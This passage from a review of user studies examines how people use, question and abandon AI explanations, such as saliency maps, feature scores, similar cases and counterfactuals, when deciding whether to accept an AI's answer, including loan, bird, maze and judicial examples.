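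Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong, and here it was wrong on two thirds of the images. In 2021, Yang, Vong and colleagues used the same proportion and showed one group of 66 people example pictures as well as maps. That group's match rate was higher than that of the group that saw no explanations when the AI was wrong (44 against 33 percent), but lower when it was right (79 against 85 percent). If those differences held at other error rates, the explanations would make people's predictions worse overall for any AI that was wrong less than about 36 percent of the time, which includes most systems in use.

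The theory predicted the results well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual match rates across the 89 images. This somewhat overstates the theory's success, because its predictions use the control group's answers, and images that mislead people without a map often mislead them with one too.

The more informative tests removed or replaced parts of the theory. When the researchers removed the comparison of maps and used the control group's answer as the prediction, the mean squared error rose by 0.014. It rose by 0.005 when they replaced cosine similarity with a sum of pixel-by-pixel differences, and by 0.015 when they replaced the exponential with a curve that does not fall steadily. All three differences were statistically significant. The comparison of maps therefore seems to contribute to the theory's accuracy, though less than a correlation of 0.86 suggests. The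 people who drew the maps were not the people who made the predictions, so the tests can't show that any individual compares the AI's map with one of their own.

*CoAX* (2026) uses the same prediction task and models the reasoning strategies that people report using. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that saliency maps most often made no difference to performance. It also found that the maps led people to infer that the AI was correct, even when it was not. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, maps made people more willing to expect a mistake. One possible reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues hid the AI's answer, so participants had to weigh two labels against the map. A user who can see the answer may imagine an explanation for that answer alone, and a map that roughly covers the right object will then seem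 acceptable.

### Overriding an answer on the screen

Like the loan officer, who can see the screener's answer, participants in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) could see the AI's answer. The 26 participants mostly had graduate degrees and experience of machine learning. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half read online biographies and picked each person's profession from five options.

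Each person first decided 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases in a different order with the AI's answer, and thought aloud as they worked. Eight cases came with feature scores from LIME, shown as a bar chart or as coloured words. The other eight came with the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 10 of the 16.

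The researchers define an intuition as any belief or rule of thumb that a person brings to the decision. In the recordings, they found intuitions about the outcome, the features and the limitations of AI, and each kind could lead people to override the AI's answer.

Some people had a strong view of the outcome and ignored the AI when it disagreed. A participant who knew something about truck drivers' pay said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." In the theory above, this is a prior that almost no explanation could change. When people with a strong view agreed with the AI, they decided quickly, sometimes without looking at the explanation.

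Other participants used what they knew about the features to find fault with the explanation. This was the closest to the comparison that Yang and colleagues describe, but it involved more than pixel overlap. One participant noticed that the model had picked out "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct" in "adjunct clinical lecturer", and concluded that the person was not really a professor. Participants also combined features, for example to work out someone's career stage from age, education and occupation.

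Participants sometimes changed their expectations to fit the explanation. When the AI answered "professor" and highlighted medical words, one participant resolved the apparent inconsistency by reinterpreting the label ("it could be medical professor") and accepted both the answer and the highlights. Yang and colleagues' theory doesn't allow for this, because it fixes the user's own maps in advance.

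The last route was to recognise a sign that the AI was unreliable, such as a heavy weight on gender or a wrong prediction for a similar case. Users can do this without having an explanation of their own.

### Why similar cases worked better than feature scores

On the income task, people were 61.1 percent accurate alone, 60.6 percent with feature scores and 71.1 percent with similar cases. On the biographies, the figures were 60.0, 64.4 and 71.2 percent. The AI alone would have scored 62.5 percent on both. With similar cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone on both tasks. With feature scores, they did so only on the biographies, by about two points. Chen and colleagues treat these numbers as exploratory because the sample was small.

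Adding the two tasks together and splitting the decisions by who was right at the start shows where the difference arose.

| Person's decision alone | AI's answer | Right at the end, feature scores | Right at the end, similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
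| Wrong | Right | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Similar cases worked better than feature scores except when the AI was right and the person had been wrong. Feature scores were then better at changing people's minds, because participants who found nothing to object to in the scores tended to accept the AI's answer.

The recordings help explain the first row. People shown feature scores switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 18 times. In eight of these cases, they admitted to having only a weak view and deferred to the AI. In six, they agreed with the explanation. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway.

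Chen and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. Feature scores interfered with people's own first impressions, especially when the colours were on top of the text. One participant said the highlights made them "think less", and another described scanning the pink and the blue instead of reading. Similar cases appeared to one side, so people could look at the case itself first.

Participants also argued over the exact sizes of feature scores. People can usually say that occupation matters more than age, but few have any idea what its score should be. Some participants still rejected right answers because they disagreed with the size of a score, which accounts for most of the six failures in the third row. With similar cases, participants only had to judge whether two people were alike, and they sometimes learned something new. One participant noticed that a biography mentioned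 the same organisation as a similar case, learned that the organisation had to do with teaching, and switched from "psychologist" to "teacher".

The biggest advantage of similar cases, though, was probably the warning people got when the AI had been wrong on both of them. This happened in 23 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. People got 20 of those 23 right. In the other 55 decisions where the AI was wrong, they got only 14 right, or 25 percent, not much better than the 21 percent they managed with feature scores. So most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing the AI's record on similar cases, and relatively little from understanding its reasons better. Feature scores could also indicate doubt, when the positive and negative scores nearly cancelled out, but few participants noticed.

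This would explain why earlier researchers got different results. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin, who had found no advantage for examples, used only examples that the AI had classified correctly, which removes the warning. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, examples lowered RSR but seemed to make the AI easier to understand. *Evaluating the Influences* also questions whether people would study examples closely enough if nobody asked them to think aloud, which is a fair doubt about Chen and colleagues' result. Chen and colleagues' participants were split on which format they preferred, and 7 of the 11 who preferred feature scores had done better with similar cases. They may have preferred feature scores because those take less effort to read.

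### When the user has nothing to compare

Someone who can't tell a Norwich terrier from a Border terrier would probably highlight the whole dog for either label. In Yang and colleagues' equation, s_A and s_B are then equal for every map, so no saliency map can change this person's mind. The 2021 experiment found a similar pattern, in which saliency maps helped people spot the AI's mistakes mainly in familiar categories, while example pictures were most useful when the category was unfamiliar and the AI was right.

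Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (the lead author is a different Chen). If a user has no knowledge of the task and can already see the AI's answer, an explanation derived only from the model can't help the user work out the right answer or whether the AI is wrong. They illustrate this with an alien who sorts articles by topic without understanding human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but can't tell whether that association is correct.

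The proof assumes that the model's answer is the best it can give. If the explanation contained information that pointed to a better answer, the model could have used it. This may be slightly too strong when it comes to error. Scores that nearly cancel out suggest that the decision was close, and a user who knows nothing about the subject could still know that close decisions are more often wrong. Even so, in a choice between two answers, the alien would usually still do best to choose the AI's.

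To see what people do without such knowledge, Chen, Feng and colleagues showed 242 people profiles consisting only of age and education, with an income prediction and a note of which feature had mattered more. For 106 of them, they replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B". Without the real names, these people had no grounds for objecting, and they agreed with the prediction 71 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who saw the names.

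The experiment also included 70 participants who did have expectations. They believed, as the researchers had assumed, that education affects income more than age does and that both raise it. When the AI gave the answer they would expect, they agreed 91 percent of the time if the explanation cited education and 84 percent if it cited age. When the AI gave the opposite answer, they agreed 25 percent of the time or less, whichever feature the explanation cited. An odd explanation therefore lowered agreement by about 7 points, while an unexpected answer lowered it by more than 60. This suggests that a loan officer who already wanted to decline an application might barely react to the red bar.

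*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes the same point about checking an AI's recommendation, with or without an explanation. The person has to know what would make the recommendation valid, which is easy for most mazes but not for most loan applications. A loan officer may know enough to question a bar for employment stability, for example, but not know what to expect from a bar for the number of recent credit checks.

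A user like this needs information from outside the model. The similar cases in Chen, Liao and colleagues' study came with their true answers, so the theorem does not apply to them. The five people who were least accurate on their own improved from 43.8 to 52.5 percent with similar cases. The researchers take this as a sign that people with little knowledge can still use the AI's errors on similar cases. This evidence is weak because people selected for a low first score tend to do better the second time anyway, and the five would have gained more on average by following the AI.

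Another option is to give the user a second explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problems themselves, and half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 61 percent of the right ones and about 53 percent of the wrong ones. With a written argument for each answer, acceptance rose to 75 percent of the right ones and about 58 percent of the wrong ones. With arguments for and against, it was 68 percent of the right ones and 47 percent of the wrong ones.

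Each group had only 25 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But arguments on both sides were the only format Palod and colleagues tested in which people accepted clearly fewer wrong answers than with no explanation. This format lets readers compare two explanations even if they can't come up with a rival one themselves.

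## Why users drop an explanation and which rules they use instead

A loan officer who finds the red bar for employment stability odd still has to decide the application, and perhaps forty more that day. The officer could check the database entry and compare the applicant with past borrowers. They could set the chart aside and judge from the file. Or they could decline, as the screener recommends. These options differ in how long they take and how often they lead to the right decision. Dropping an explanation can therefore be a reasonable choice about effort, and people sometimes do it without having found anything wrong.

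### What it costs to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose strategically, though not always consciously, between engaging with a task and relying on the AI. Many researchers had instead attributed overreliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Engaging means solving the problem alone or checking the AI's answer, with or without an explanation. This takes effort, while relying takes almost none, and it is worthwhile only if the person values a right answer. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

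They tested this in five experiments with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. In some conditions people also saw the AI's route, which was correct when the suggested exit was right and passed through a wall when the exit was wrong.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. When people saw only the suggested exit, they overrelied on the AI more in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10, presumably because checking took more work. Highlighting the route made no difference at either size, although the researchers had expected it to help at 25 by 25. It reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50, where following a coloured line and looking for a wall is far easier than solving the maze.

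Other experiments changed the form of the explanation. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce overreliance at any maze size, because tracing them through the maze was as much work as solving it, according to Stanford HAI's plain-language article *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023). A highlight that stopped at the wall worked better than a complete one, and one that changed colour after the wall worked better still, especially on the hardest mazes.

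The last two experiments dealt with the benefits. In one, a bonus for right answers lowered overreliance. In the other, people could solve mazes alone for a fixed sum or accept less money and have the AI's help. They gave up more money for help when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to check.

These results fit the account well, but the maze is a very favourable case for it. Users can easily spot a line through a wall, and it always means that the exit is wrong. Recognising an odd bar on the officer's chart takes knowledge, and the recommendation may still be right.

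This may be why Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found the opposite pattern. Their feature-based explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. In a bigger maze, the route is harder to find, but a crossed wall is just as easy to see. In a difficult loan application, whatever makes the decision hard also makes the chart hard to assess. Whether an explanation reduces overreliance probably depends on how much harder the decision is than the check.

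### Trading accuracy against time

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, built this kind of choice into CoXAM, a computer model of the user (distinct from *CoAX*). They began by asking 24 undergraduates to think aloud while working with two kinds of explanation: a table of weights to multiply by each attribute's value, and a decision tree. The students predicted whether an AI would classify a wine or a mushroom as "Type 1" or "Type 2", then tried to flip the classification by changing one attribute. The neutral labels kept them from using what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

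The researchers identified seven strategies. To predict the AI's output from weights, some students did rough sums, while others went by which values looked high and whether each counted for or against. With a tree, they followed the branches. To flip the output, they calculated the change needed, estimated it by feel, or moved an attribute across a threshold at the top or bottom of the tree. Some simply repeated a change they had made to an earlier case. (The paper counts the two threshold moves separately in its interviews and merges them in the model.)

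CoXAM gives each strategy s a value:

V(s) = U(s) − γ × E[T(s)]

U(s) is the probability that the strategy gives the right answer, E[T(s)] is the expected time in seconds, and γ is the penalty the person puts on each second. The model allows about one second for reading a number and two for a mental calculation. For predictions, it adds deliberation time, which is longer when the evidence is nearly balanced. A program then learns by trial and error to select strategies with a high value.

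The same formula can describe the loan officer's choice, with invented numbers. Suppose the officer is right 72 percent of the time when judging from the file, which takes 30 seconds. Accepting the screener's answer takes 5 seconds and is right 80 percent of the time. Checking the chart thoroughly takes 90 seconds and raises accuracy to 86 percent. If we subtract 0.1 percentage points of accuracy for each second spent, the values are 69 for the file, 79.5 for accepting and 77 for checking, so the officer accepts. A clearer chart that cut the check to 40 seconds would raise its value to 82 and make it the best option. Higher stakes would also favor checking. If accuracy mattered twice as much relative to time, the 90-second check would have a value of 81.5, compared with 79.75 for accepting. The same two changes reduced overreliance in the mazes.

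To test CoXAM, Rawshan and colleagues had 340 online participants make 40 predictions and 40 changes each. They adjusted CoXAM's settings to fit each person and compared its average accuracy with people's in 12 experimental conditions. The correlation was 0.91 for predictions, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, and 0.72 for changes, with a typical error of 5.5 points. This is a good fit, but it was easier to achieve because the researchers had tuned CoXAM on the same people's answers.

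CoXAM also suggests that people give up some accuracy to save time. On the wine task, reading the weights intuitively was slightly more accurate than following the tree. But by the model's estimates, participants who saw both formats favoured the tree, which took 9.1 seconds instead of 11.1. When people had to flip the output using a tree, an estimated 43 percent or so of their attempts repeated an earlier change, which was the quickest strategy but the least accurate. These shares are inferred from the model, as nobody asked the 340 participants how they had decided.

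Users may stop looking at a table of weights for the harmless reason that they have already learned what it shows. After practice, people who had learned from weights predicted the AI's output about equally well with and without the weights on the screen. People who had learned from trees did much worse without the tree, with accuracy on mushrooms falling from 79 to 64 percent.

CoXAM does not fully cover the officer's situation. Participants had to work out the AI's output, so they could not choose to accept it. The model also has no step for noticing that an explanation is wrong and dropping it. Participants could have done this in the experiment, because the explanation implied a different output from the AI's in one case out of ten.

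### Confusion, irrelevance and apparent error

In both accounts so far, people stop using explanations that take too much work. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) describes eight US judges who stopped for other reasons. All eight worked in courts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that rates, from 1 to 6, the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again. Local rules turn these ratings into a recommendation, from release with few conditions to much stricter ones.

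The judges thought aloud as they decided realistic but invented cases, averaging 4.4 cases each in about an hour. After each decision, they saw counterfactual explanations, for example that one more missed court date would have made the recommendation stricter. The system has only nine inputs, so the researchers could find these explanations by trying every combination. The explanations were therefore faithful to the system, and any trouble the judges had with them must have had another cause.

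The judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for real updates to the defendant's record. One judge said they were "at an impasse" because one box listed changes that would make the recommendation stricter, another listed changes that would relax it, and both sets couldn't be true of the same person. When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges went back to their original decisions.

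After four interviews, the researchers suspected that their instructions were at fault, so they gave the other four judges a live presentation on what counterfactuals mean and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then explain counterfactuals correctly, but they still ignored them. The presentation reduced the confusion but did not make the explanations seem relevant.

Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training explains the judges' reaction. Lawyers often ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, but not what would follow if the defendant had a different past. This is plausible, although the study had no comparison group without legal training. The judges were also partly right, because a hypothetical missed court date is no reason to detain anyone. But it can show how easily the tool's recommendation changes, which affects how much weight the recommendation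 deserves. One judge saw this and said that a jump of several levels after one small change would make them question "the underlying math".

Users can also find an explanation unnecessary because they already agree with the AI. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that estimates the risk of a patient's treatment failing. One clinician said they might open the explanation if the AI's rating differed from their own impression, but probably wouldn't bother if the two matched. This rule saves time when the explanation is least likely to change a decision, but a clinician who followed it wouldn't check the explanation when they and the AI had made the same mistake.

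Others at the clinic had different reasons for wanting or not wanting explanations. Some found a chart confusing because it numbered patients' visits instead of dating them. One saw little use for a risk rating because they could look at the patient's viral load. Another wanted to know the causes of the risk so they could act on them, for example by addressing a patient's lack of transport if it accounted for half the risk. The mock-up used fixed examples, so these remarks show what clinicians expect to do, which may differ from what they do on a busy day.

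Unlike the officer with the red bar, none of these people had caught an explanation in an error. A user who loses confidence in the AI just because they can't follow its explanation is making a mistake, since they have learned nothing about whether the answer is right. They may have a reason to doubt the answer if they understand the explanation and see that it contradicts the file.

### How closely people read

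Many people never reach either reaction. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked online participants to predict from students' records whether each student would finish university or drop out. Each of the 283 people in the analysis judged 15 students, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion, which was right for 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had influenced it most, shown as highlights on the data, a bar chart or written text.

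In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling people to choose the wrong option. Of those shown it, 87 percent did not follow it. This figure probably exaggerates how little people read in general, because the case was the easiest of the set and everyone shown the instruction had already chosen the answer the AI then suggested. Some may also have read the instruction but declined to give an answer they knew was wrong.

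The timings show a similar pattern, though. In 45 percent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. When the AI agreed with them, they took about half as long to make their final decision as when it disagreed, which is close to what the HIV clinician described. Quick decisions were no less accurate. People were right in 75 percent of final decisions made in under two seconds and 67 percent of those that took over twenty seconds, probably because they hurried through the easy cases.

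When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 43 percent of the time. They switched in 48 percent of cases where the AI was right (the RAIR) and 34 percent where it was wrong (an RSR of 66 percent), so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 percent alone to 72.3 percent with the AI, but they would have reached 73.3 percent by always accepting its suggestion.

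Longer formats seemed more persuasive. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read written explanations switched 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong, so the texts convinced them almost regardless of whether the advice was good. For people with AI experience, the figures were 51 and 37 percent. But the comparison between formats is weak, because some of the difference may come from the AI rather than the format. Spillner and colleagues tested highlights, and suggestions without explanations, in an earlier round with a staged AI whose answers they had chosen in advance. They tested texts and bar charts later with a real model.

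### Four fallback rules

A user who has dropped an explanation, or never read it, still has to decide somehow. The most obvious rule is to use one's own knowledge of the case. The judges looked mainly at the charge, whether it involved violence, and the defendant's record. One considered the risk tool "totally not valid for domestic violence cases". Participants in the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues also relied on their own knowledge when they had a strong view of the answer. One, for example, knew what truck drivers earn.

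This rule is only as reliable as the user's knowledge, which people can overestimate. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Without help, the tutors were right 70 percent of the time and the online workers 71 percent. With GPT-4's verdict, its reasons and highlighted text, the tutors reached 73 percent and the online workers 77 percent. GPT-4 alone was right 80 percent of the time. The tutors followed fewer of its wrong verdicts than the online workers did, but lost more by overriding right ones. Their training seems to have made them more confident in their own judgement than their accuracy on this task justified.

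People can also decide by one salient feature. Prescribing clinicians at the HIV clinic looked first at viral load and CD4 count, a measure of immune health, to judge whether treatment was working. One student in Rawshan and colleagues' interviews knew that a mushroom's width had a large weight, and planned to keep changing it until the prediction flipped. A single feature is quick to check and often informative, but this approach fails when something else decides the case, such as when losing housing makes a patient with good test results stop taking medication. The clinicians knew this, and several wanted the tool to include such factors.

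Another rule is to assume that the AI will behave as it did on the last case, so whatever worked then will work again. This explains the reused changes in the CoXAM study. A loan officer using this rule who had once seen the screener decline someone over recent credit checks would assume the same reason the next time. Users can apply the rule without an explanation from the AI and with hardly any thought. But a change that flips the decision in one case may do nothing in another that is much further from the threshold.

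Finally, people can fall back on accepting the AI's answer, which the judges did for several reasons. One followed the tool when its ratings were at either extreme and looked at the details only for ratings of 3 to 5. Another deferred to it in close cases for consistency. Explanation quality would hardly have mattered to a third, who said that judges were asked during training for a pilot programme to follow the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate them.

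An officer will rely on the screener too little if they always trust the file, and too much if they always accept the screener's answer.

### Keeping the explanation by changing something else

A user who notices a flaw can also try to explain it away. Chen, Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which most people who saw a flawed explanation of a right answer tried to reconcile the two instead of immediately doubting the answer, like the participant mentioned earlier who decided that "professor" must mean a medical professor. The loan officer might reason that eleven years with one employer makes an applicant vulnerable if that employer closes. That could be exactly what the model has learned, or it could equally be a story the officer has invented to explain a typing error. An officer who is good at inventing such stories is less likely to find out which it is.

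Users may also conclude that the system is more complicated than it seemed. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, recorded this in 1,250 people who had to work out how a social media feed ranked its posts. Each person saw the results of one of 25 ranking algorithms, with no explanation. They practised with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher.

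More than 50 people described adding features to their theory after a practice question proved it wrong. One started with the time of posting, then added replies, retweets and likes, and thought political content might matter too. People whose theories had several features rarely said how the features combined. This made the theories hard to use, and also hard to disprove, since some combination could explain almost any ranking. People whose theory was completely wrong predicted 55 percent of rankings correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the number of features made little difference.

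About half of the participants relied on a single feature, and many chose it by habit. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44 percent believed that it used them. People got 85 percent of predictions right when the algorithm consistently followed one familiar idea, such as ranking by likes or by toxicity, compared with 54 percent for the other algorithms.

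Dropping a theory could be a mistake too. One person first thought that the feed ranked news above opinion, and then "had no idea". The algorithm did rank factual-sounding posts higher, but the researchers had added random noise, so the person gave up a correct theory because of random exceptions. A loan officer could likewise drop an explanation that is right in general because it looks wrong in one case.

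### When falling back makes sense

Whether an odd explanation is a good reason to overrule the AI depends on how often the AI gives odd explanations for right answers and for wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its explanation looks odd in 30 percent of the cases where it is right and 60 percent of those where it is wrong. Then 24 right answers and 12 wrong ones have odd explanations, so the AI is still right in 67 percent of the cases where its explanation looks odd.

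Now suppose that odd explanations accompany only 10 percent of right answers. Odd explanations then come with 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so the AI is right in 40 percent of these cases. The table compares the two situations for a user who is right 60 percent of the time without the AI.

| | Odd explanation with 30% of right answers | Odd explanation with 10% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
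| AI right, explanation odd | 24 | 8 |
| AI wrong, explanation odd | 12 | 12 |
| Chance that the AI is right after an odd explanation | 67% | 40% |
| Right decisions out of 100, always accepting the AI's answer | 80 | 80 |
| Right decisions out of 100, using own judgement after an odd explanation | 77.6 | 84 |

In the first situation, the user should accept the answer despite the odd explanation. Relying on their own judgement instead leads to 2.4 fewer right decisions per hundred there, but 4 more per hundred in the second situation. The explanations might look equally strange in both, so the user can't tell which situation they are in from a single explanation.

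More generally, let r be the share of cases where the AI is right and q the share where the user is right alone. Let a be the share of right answers that come with an odd explanation, and b the share of wrong ones. Falling back on one's own judgement is better when

b ÷ a > [ r ÷ (1 − r) ] × [ (1 − q) ÷ q ]

For the user in the table, the right-hand side is 4 × 0.67, so odd explanations must be at least about 2.7 times as common with wrong answers as with right ones to justify overruling the AI. They are twice as common in the first situation and six times as common in the second, so only the second meets this threshold. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, the threshold would rise to almost 13, so users should overrule a very accurate AI only on a very reliable sign of error. The threshold would have been only about 1.4 for the average participant in Spillner and colleagues' study,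 who was right 65.5 percent of the time alone.

This ratio depends on why the explanation is odd. If the explaining program misdescribes the model at random, odd explanations are equally common with right and wrong answers, so the ratio is 1. The user should then ignore the explanation but trust the answer as much as before. If the explanation faithfully shows that the model used a wrong figure, such as eleven months of employment instead of eleven years, the ratio is probably much higher. The maze is the extreme case, because a route through a wall never accompanied a right answer. Real explaining programs may fall in between, since unusual cases could cause errors in both the program and the model.

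The calculation also assumes that the user is as accurate on cases with odd explanations as on other cases. If those cases are harder for everyone, a user who is right 60 percent of the time overall may do worse on them, which would make falling back less attractive.

To estimate a and b, a user needs to find out afterwards which answers were right. Participants in the maze and dropout studies got no such feedback while making the decisions that counted. The loan officer gets some, but a borrower may default years after the decision, and nobody learns whether an applicant the bank turned down would have repaid.

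## Experiments with deliberately wrong explanations

Users can rarely find out how often odd explanations accompany wrong answers, but researchers can control how often they do. They can write a bad explanation, or select a real one they have checked and found wrong, attach it to a right or wrong answer, and observe how people respond.

The experiments' results vary, partly because they made the explanations wrong in different ways. Some changed how faithfully the explanation reflected the model, and others changed how accurate it was about the bird, the puzzle or the X-ray. Hardly any measured whether people had stopped using the explanation, so most of the evidence on whether they did is inferred from the answers they gave.

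### Learning from misplaced heatmaps

Baer and colleagues tested how faithful explanations must be for people to work out what an AI is doing. They used abstract curves with unlabelled axes instead of photographs or loan files so that people could not guess the AI's answer from their own knowledge. All 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

Each curve was a randomly wandering line with an added peak or valley that covered 15 percent of its length. The simulated AI put curves with an added peak in Class A and curves with an added valley in Class B. The random part of the line had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could not pick out the added one by eye. A heatmap highlighted its location but did not indicate whether it was a peak or a valley. Participants had to look at the highlighted shape and learn which class it belonged to. They practised on 20 curves, seeing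 the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

For one group, the highlight sat exactly on the feature. For the other three, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped the feature. The feature was 30 points long, so the shifts were roughly 5, 9 and 14 points. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same.

| Overlap with the true feature | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the AI's rule afterwards |
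|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell at each step and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 points or more, which is two extra errors in 20. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 percent overlap than at 100, and it fell significantly between 85 and 70. Between 70 and 55, they found no significant fall and could rule out one of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100 and 85 was inconclusive because the data were consistent with anything from a loss of almost 15 points to a gain of almost 2.

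They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 percent overlap, below which further errors make no difference. A threshold in that range seems right, but the level scores below it are weaker evidence than they look that errors stop mattering. People with 70 percent overlap were already only four points above guessing, so a further fall of 10 points would have put them below chance.

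The averages also combine very different individual results. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70 and 55 percent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right, and scores in these two groups varied not much more than the standard deviation of about 11 percentage points expected if everyone had guessed. So misplacing the highlight mostly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

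It is unclear why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. Some may have misunderstood the format. When asked what pattern the AI used, six people in that group described only the coloured areas, not the curve underneath. Others could use the heatmap but could not say what they had learned. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two named none.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With perfect heatmaps, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70 percent overlap, 40 percent still agreed, and with 55 percent overlap, 37 percent did, although nobody in those two groups could predict the AI well. Self-ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with perfect heatmaps, and even there only at 0.28 to 0.43.

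Baer and colleagues set out to vary fidelity, but their simulated AI was always right and always used the true rule. A misplaced highlight was therefore wrong about both the curve and the AI, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two errors. It also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a misplaced heatmap is worse than none. Because the important feature was hidden, people without a heatmap would probably have guessed too. If so, the worst heatmaps were useless but not harmful.

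The researchers also did not measure whether participants stopped using the heatmap. Those who stopped had nothing else to go on, so they would have given the same near-random answers as those who kept trusting it.

Earlier researchers had compared real explanation methods and, according to Baer and colleagues, found no clear link between fidelity scores and how well people did the tasks. But the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, and the tasks used images, which people could often recognise without help. Using curves avoided both problems but made the task unlike most people's work.

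### Birds with the wrong pictures

In most workplaces, people see the AI's answer and decide whether to accept it. Morrison and colleagues studied this with 136 people who identified 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's identification and an explanation. A short test divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84 percent, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39 percent. The AI identified six birds correctly and six incorrectly, with three correct and three incorrect explanations in each group of six.

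About half of the participants read descriptions, which counted as incorrect if they misdescribed the species the AI had named. The others saw the three most similar training pictures, which counted as incorrect if at least two showed a different species. In one example, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler but presented a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart as the most similar birds.

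Neither version tested fidelity. The mismatched pictures were the closest to the photograph according to the model's own features, so they may have correctly shown that the identification had a weak basis. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis of the same data, describes the errors in the text as factual and those in the pictures as logical.

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's right answers (RAIR) and how often they kept their own right answers when the AI was wrong (RSR).

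| Participants and format | RAIR, correct explanation | RAIR, incorrect explanation | RSR, correct explanation | RSR, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, pictures | 91% | 65% | 4% | 6% |
| Experts, pictures | 56% | 40% | 29% | 57% |
| Non-experts, text | 89% | 86% | 5% | 0% |
| Experts, text | 43% | 50% | 49% | 40% |

Pictures that did not match the AI's identification made non-experts much less willing to accept its right answers. They may have had the same effect on experts, though that difference could be due to chance. Experts also kept their own right answers about twice as often when the pictures did not match. When all three pictures showed the species the AI had named, experts gave in to most of its wrong answers.

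Some mismatched pictures may have helped by showing the right answer. In one case, the AI identified a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but all three of its pictures showed Tennessee warblers. The researchers classed this explanation as incorrect, but it would have supported the judgement of an expert who had already recognised the bird.

False statements in the text had no detectable effect on either group. Readers need to know what cerulean warblers look like to notice that a grey head is wrong, while anyone can see that three pictures show three different birds. The researchers also varied the tone, from "definitely" to "might be", with no detectable effect on reliance.

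The non-experts' near-zero RSR is little evidence of how they treat explanations, because they identified only about 7 percent of the birds on their own and so rarely had a correct answer to keep. Across both formats, their final accuracy was about 49 percent with correct explanations and 40 percent with incorrect ones. Experts did better than the AI alone even when the explanations were incorrect.

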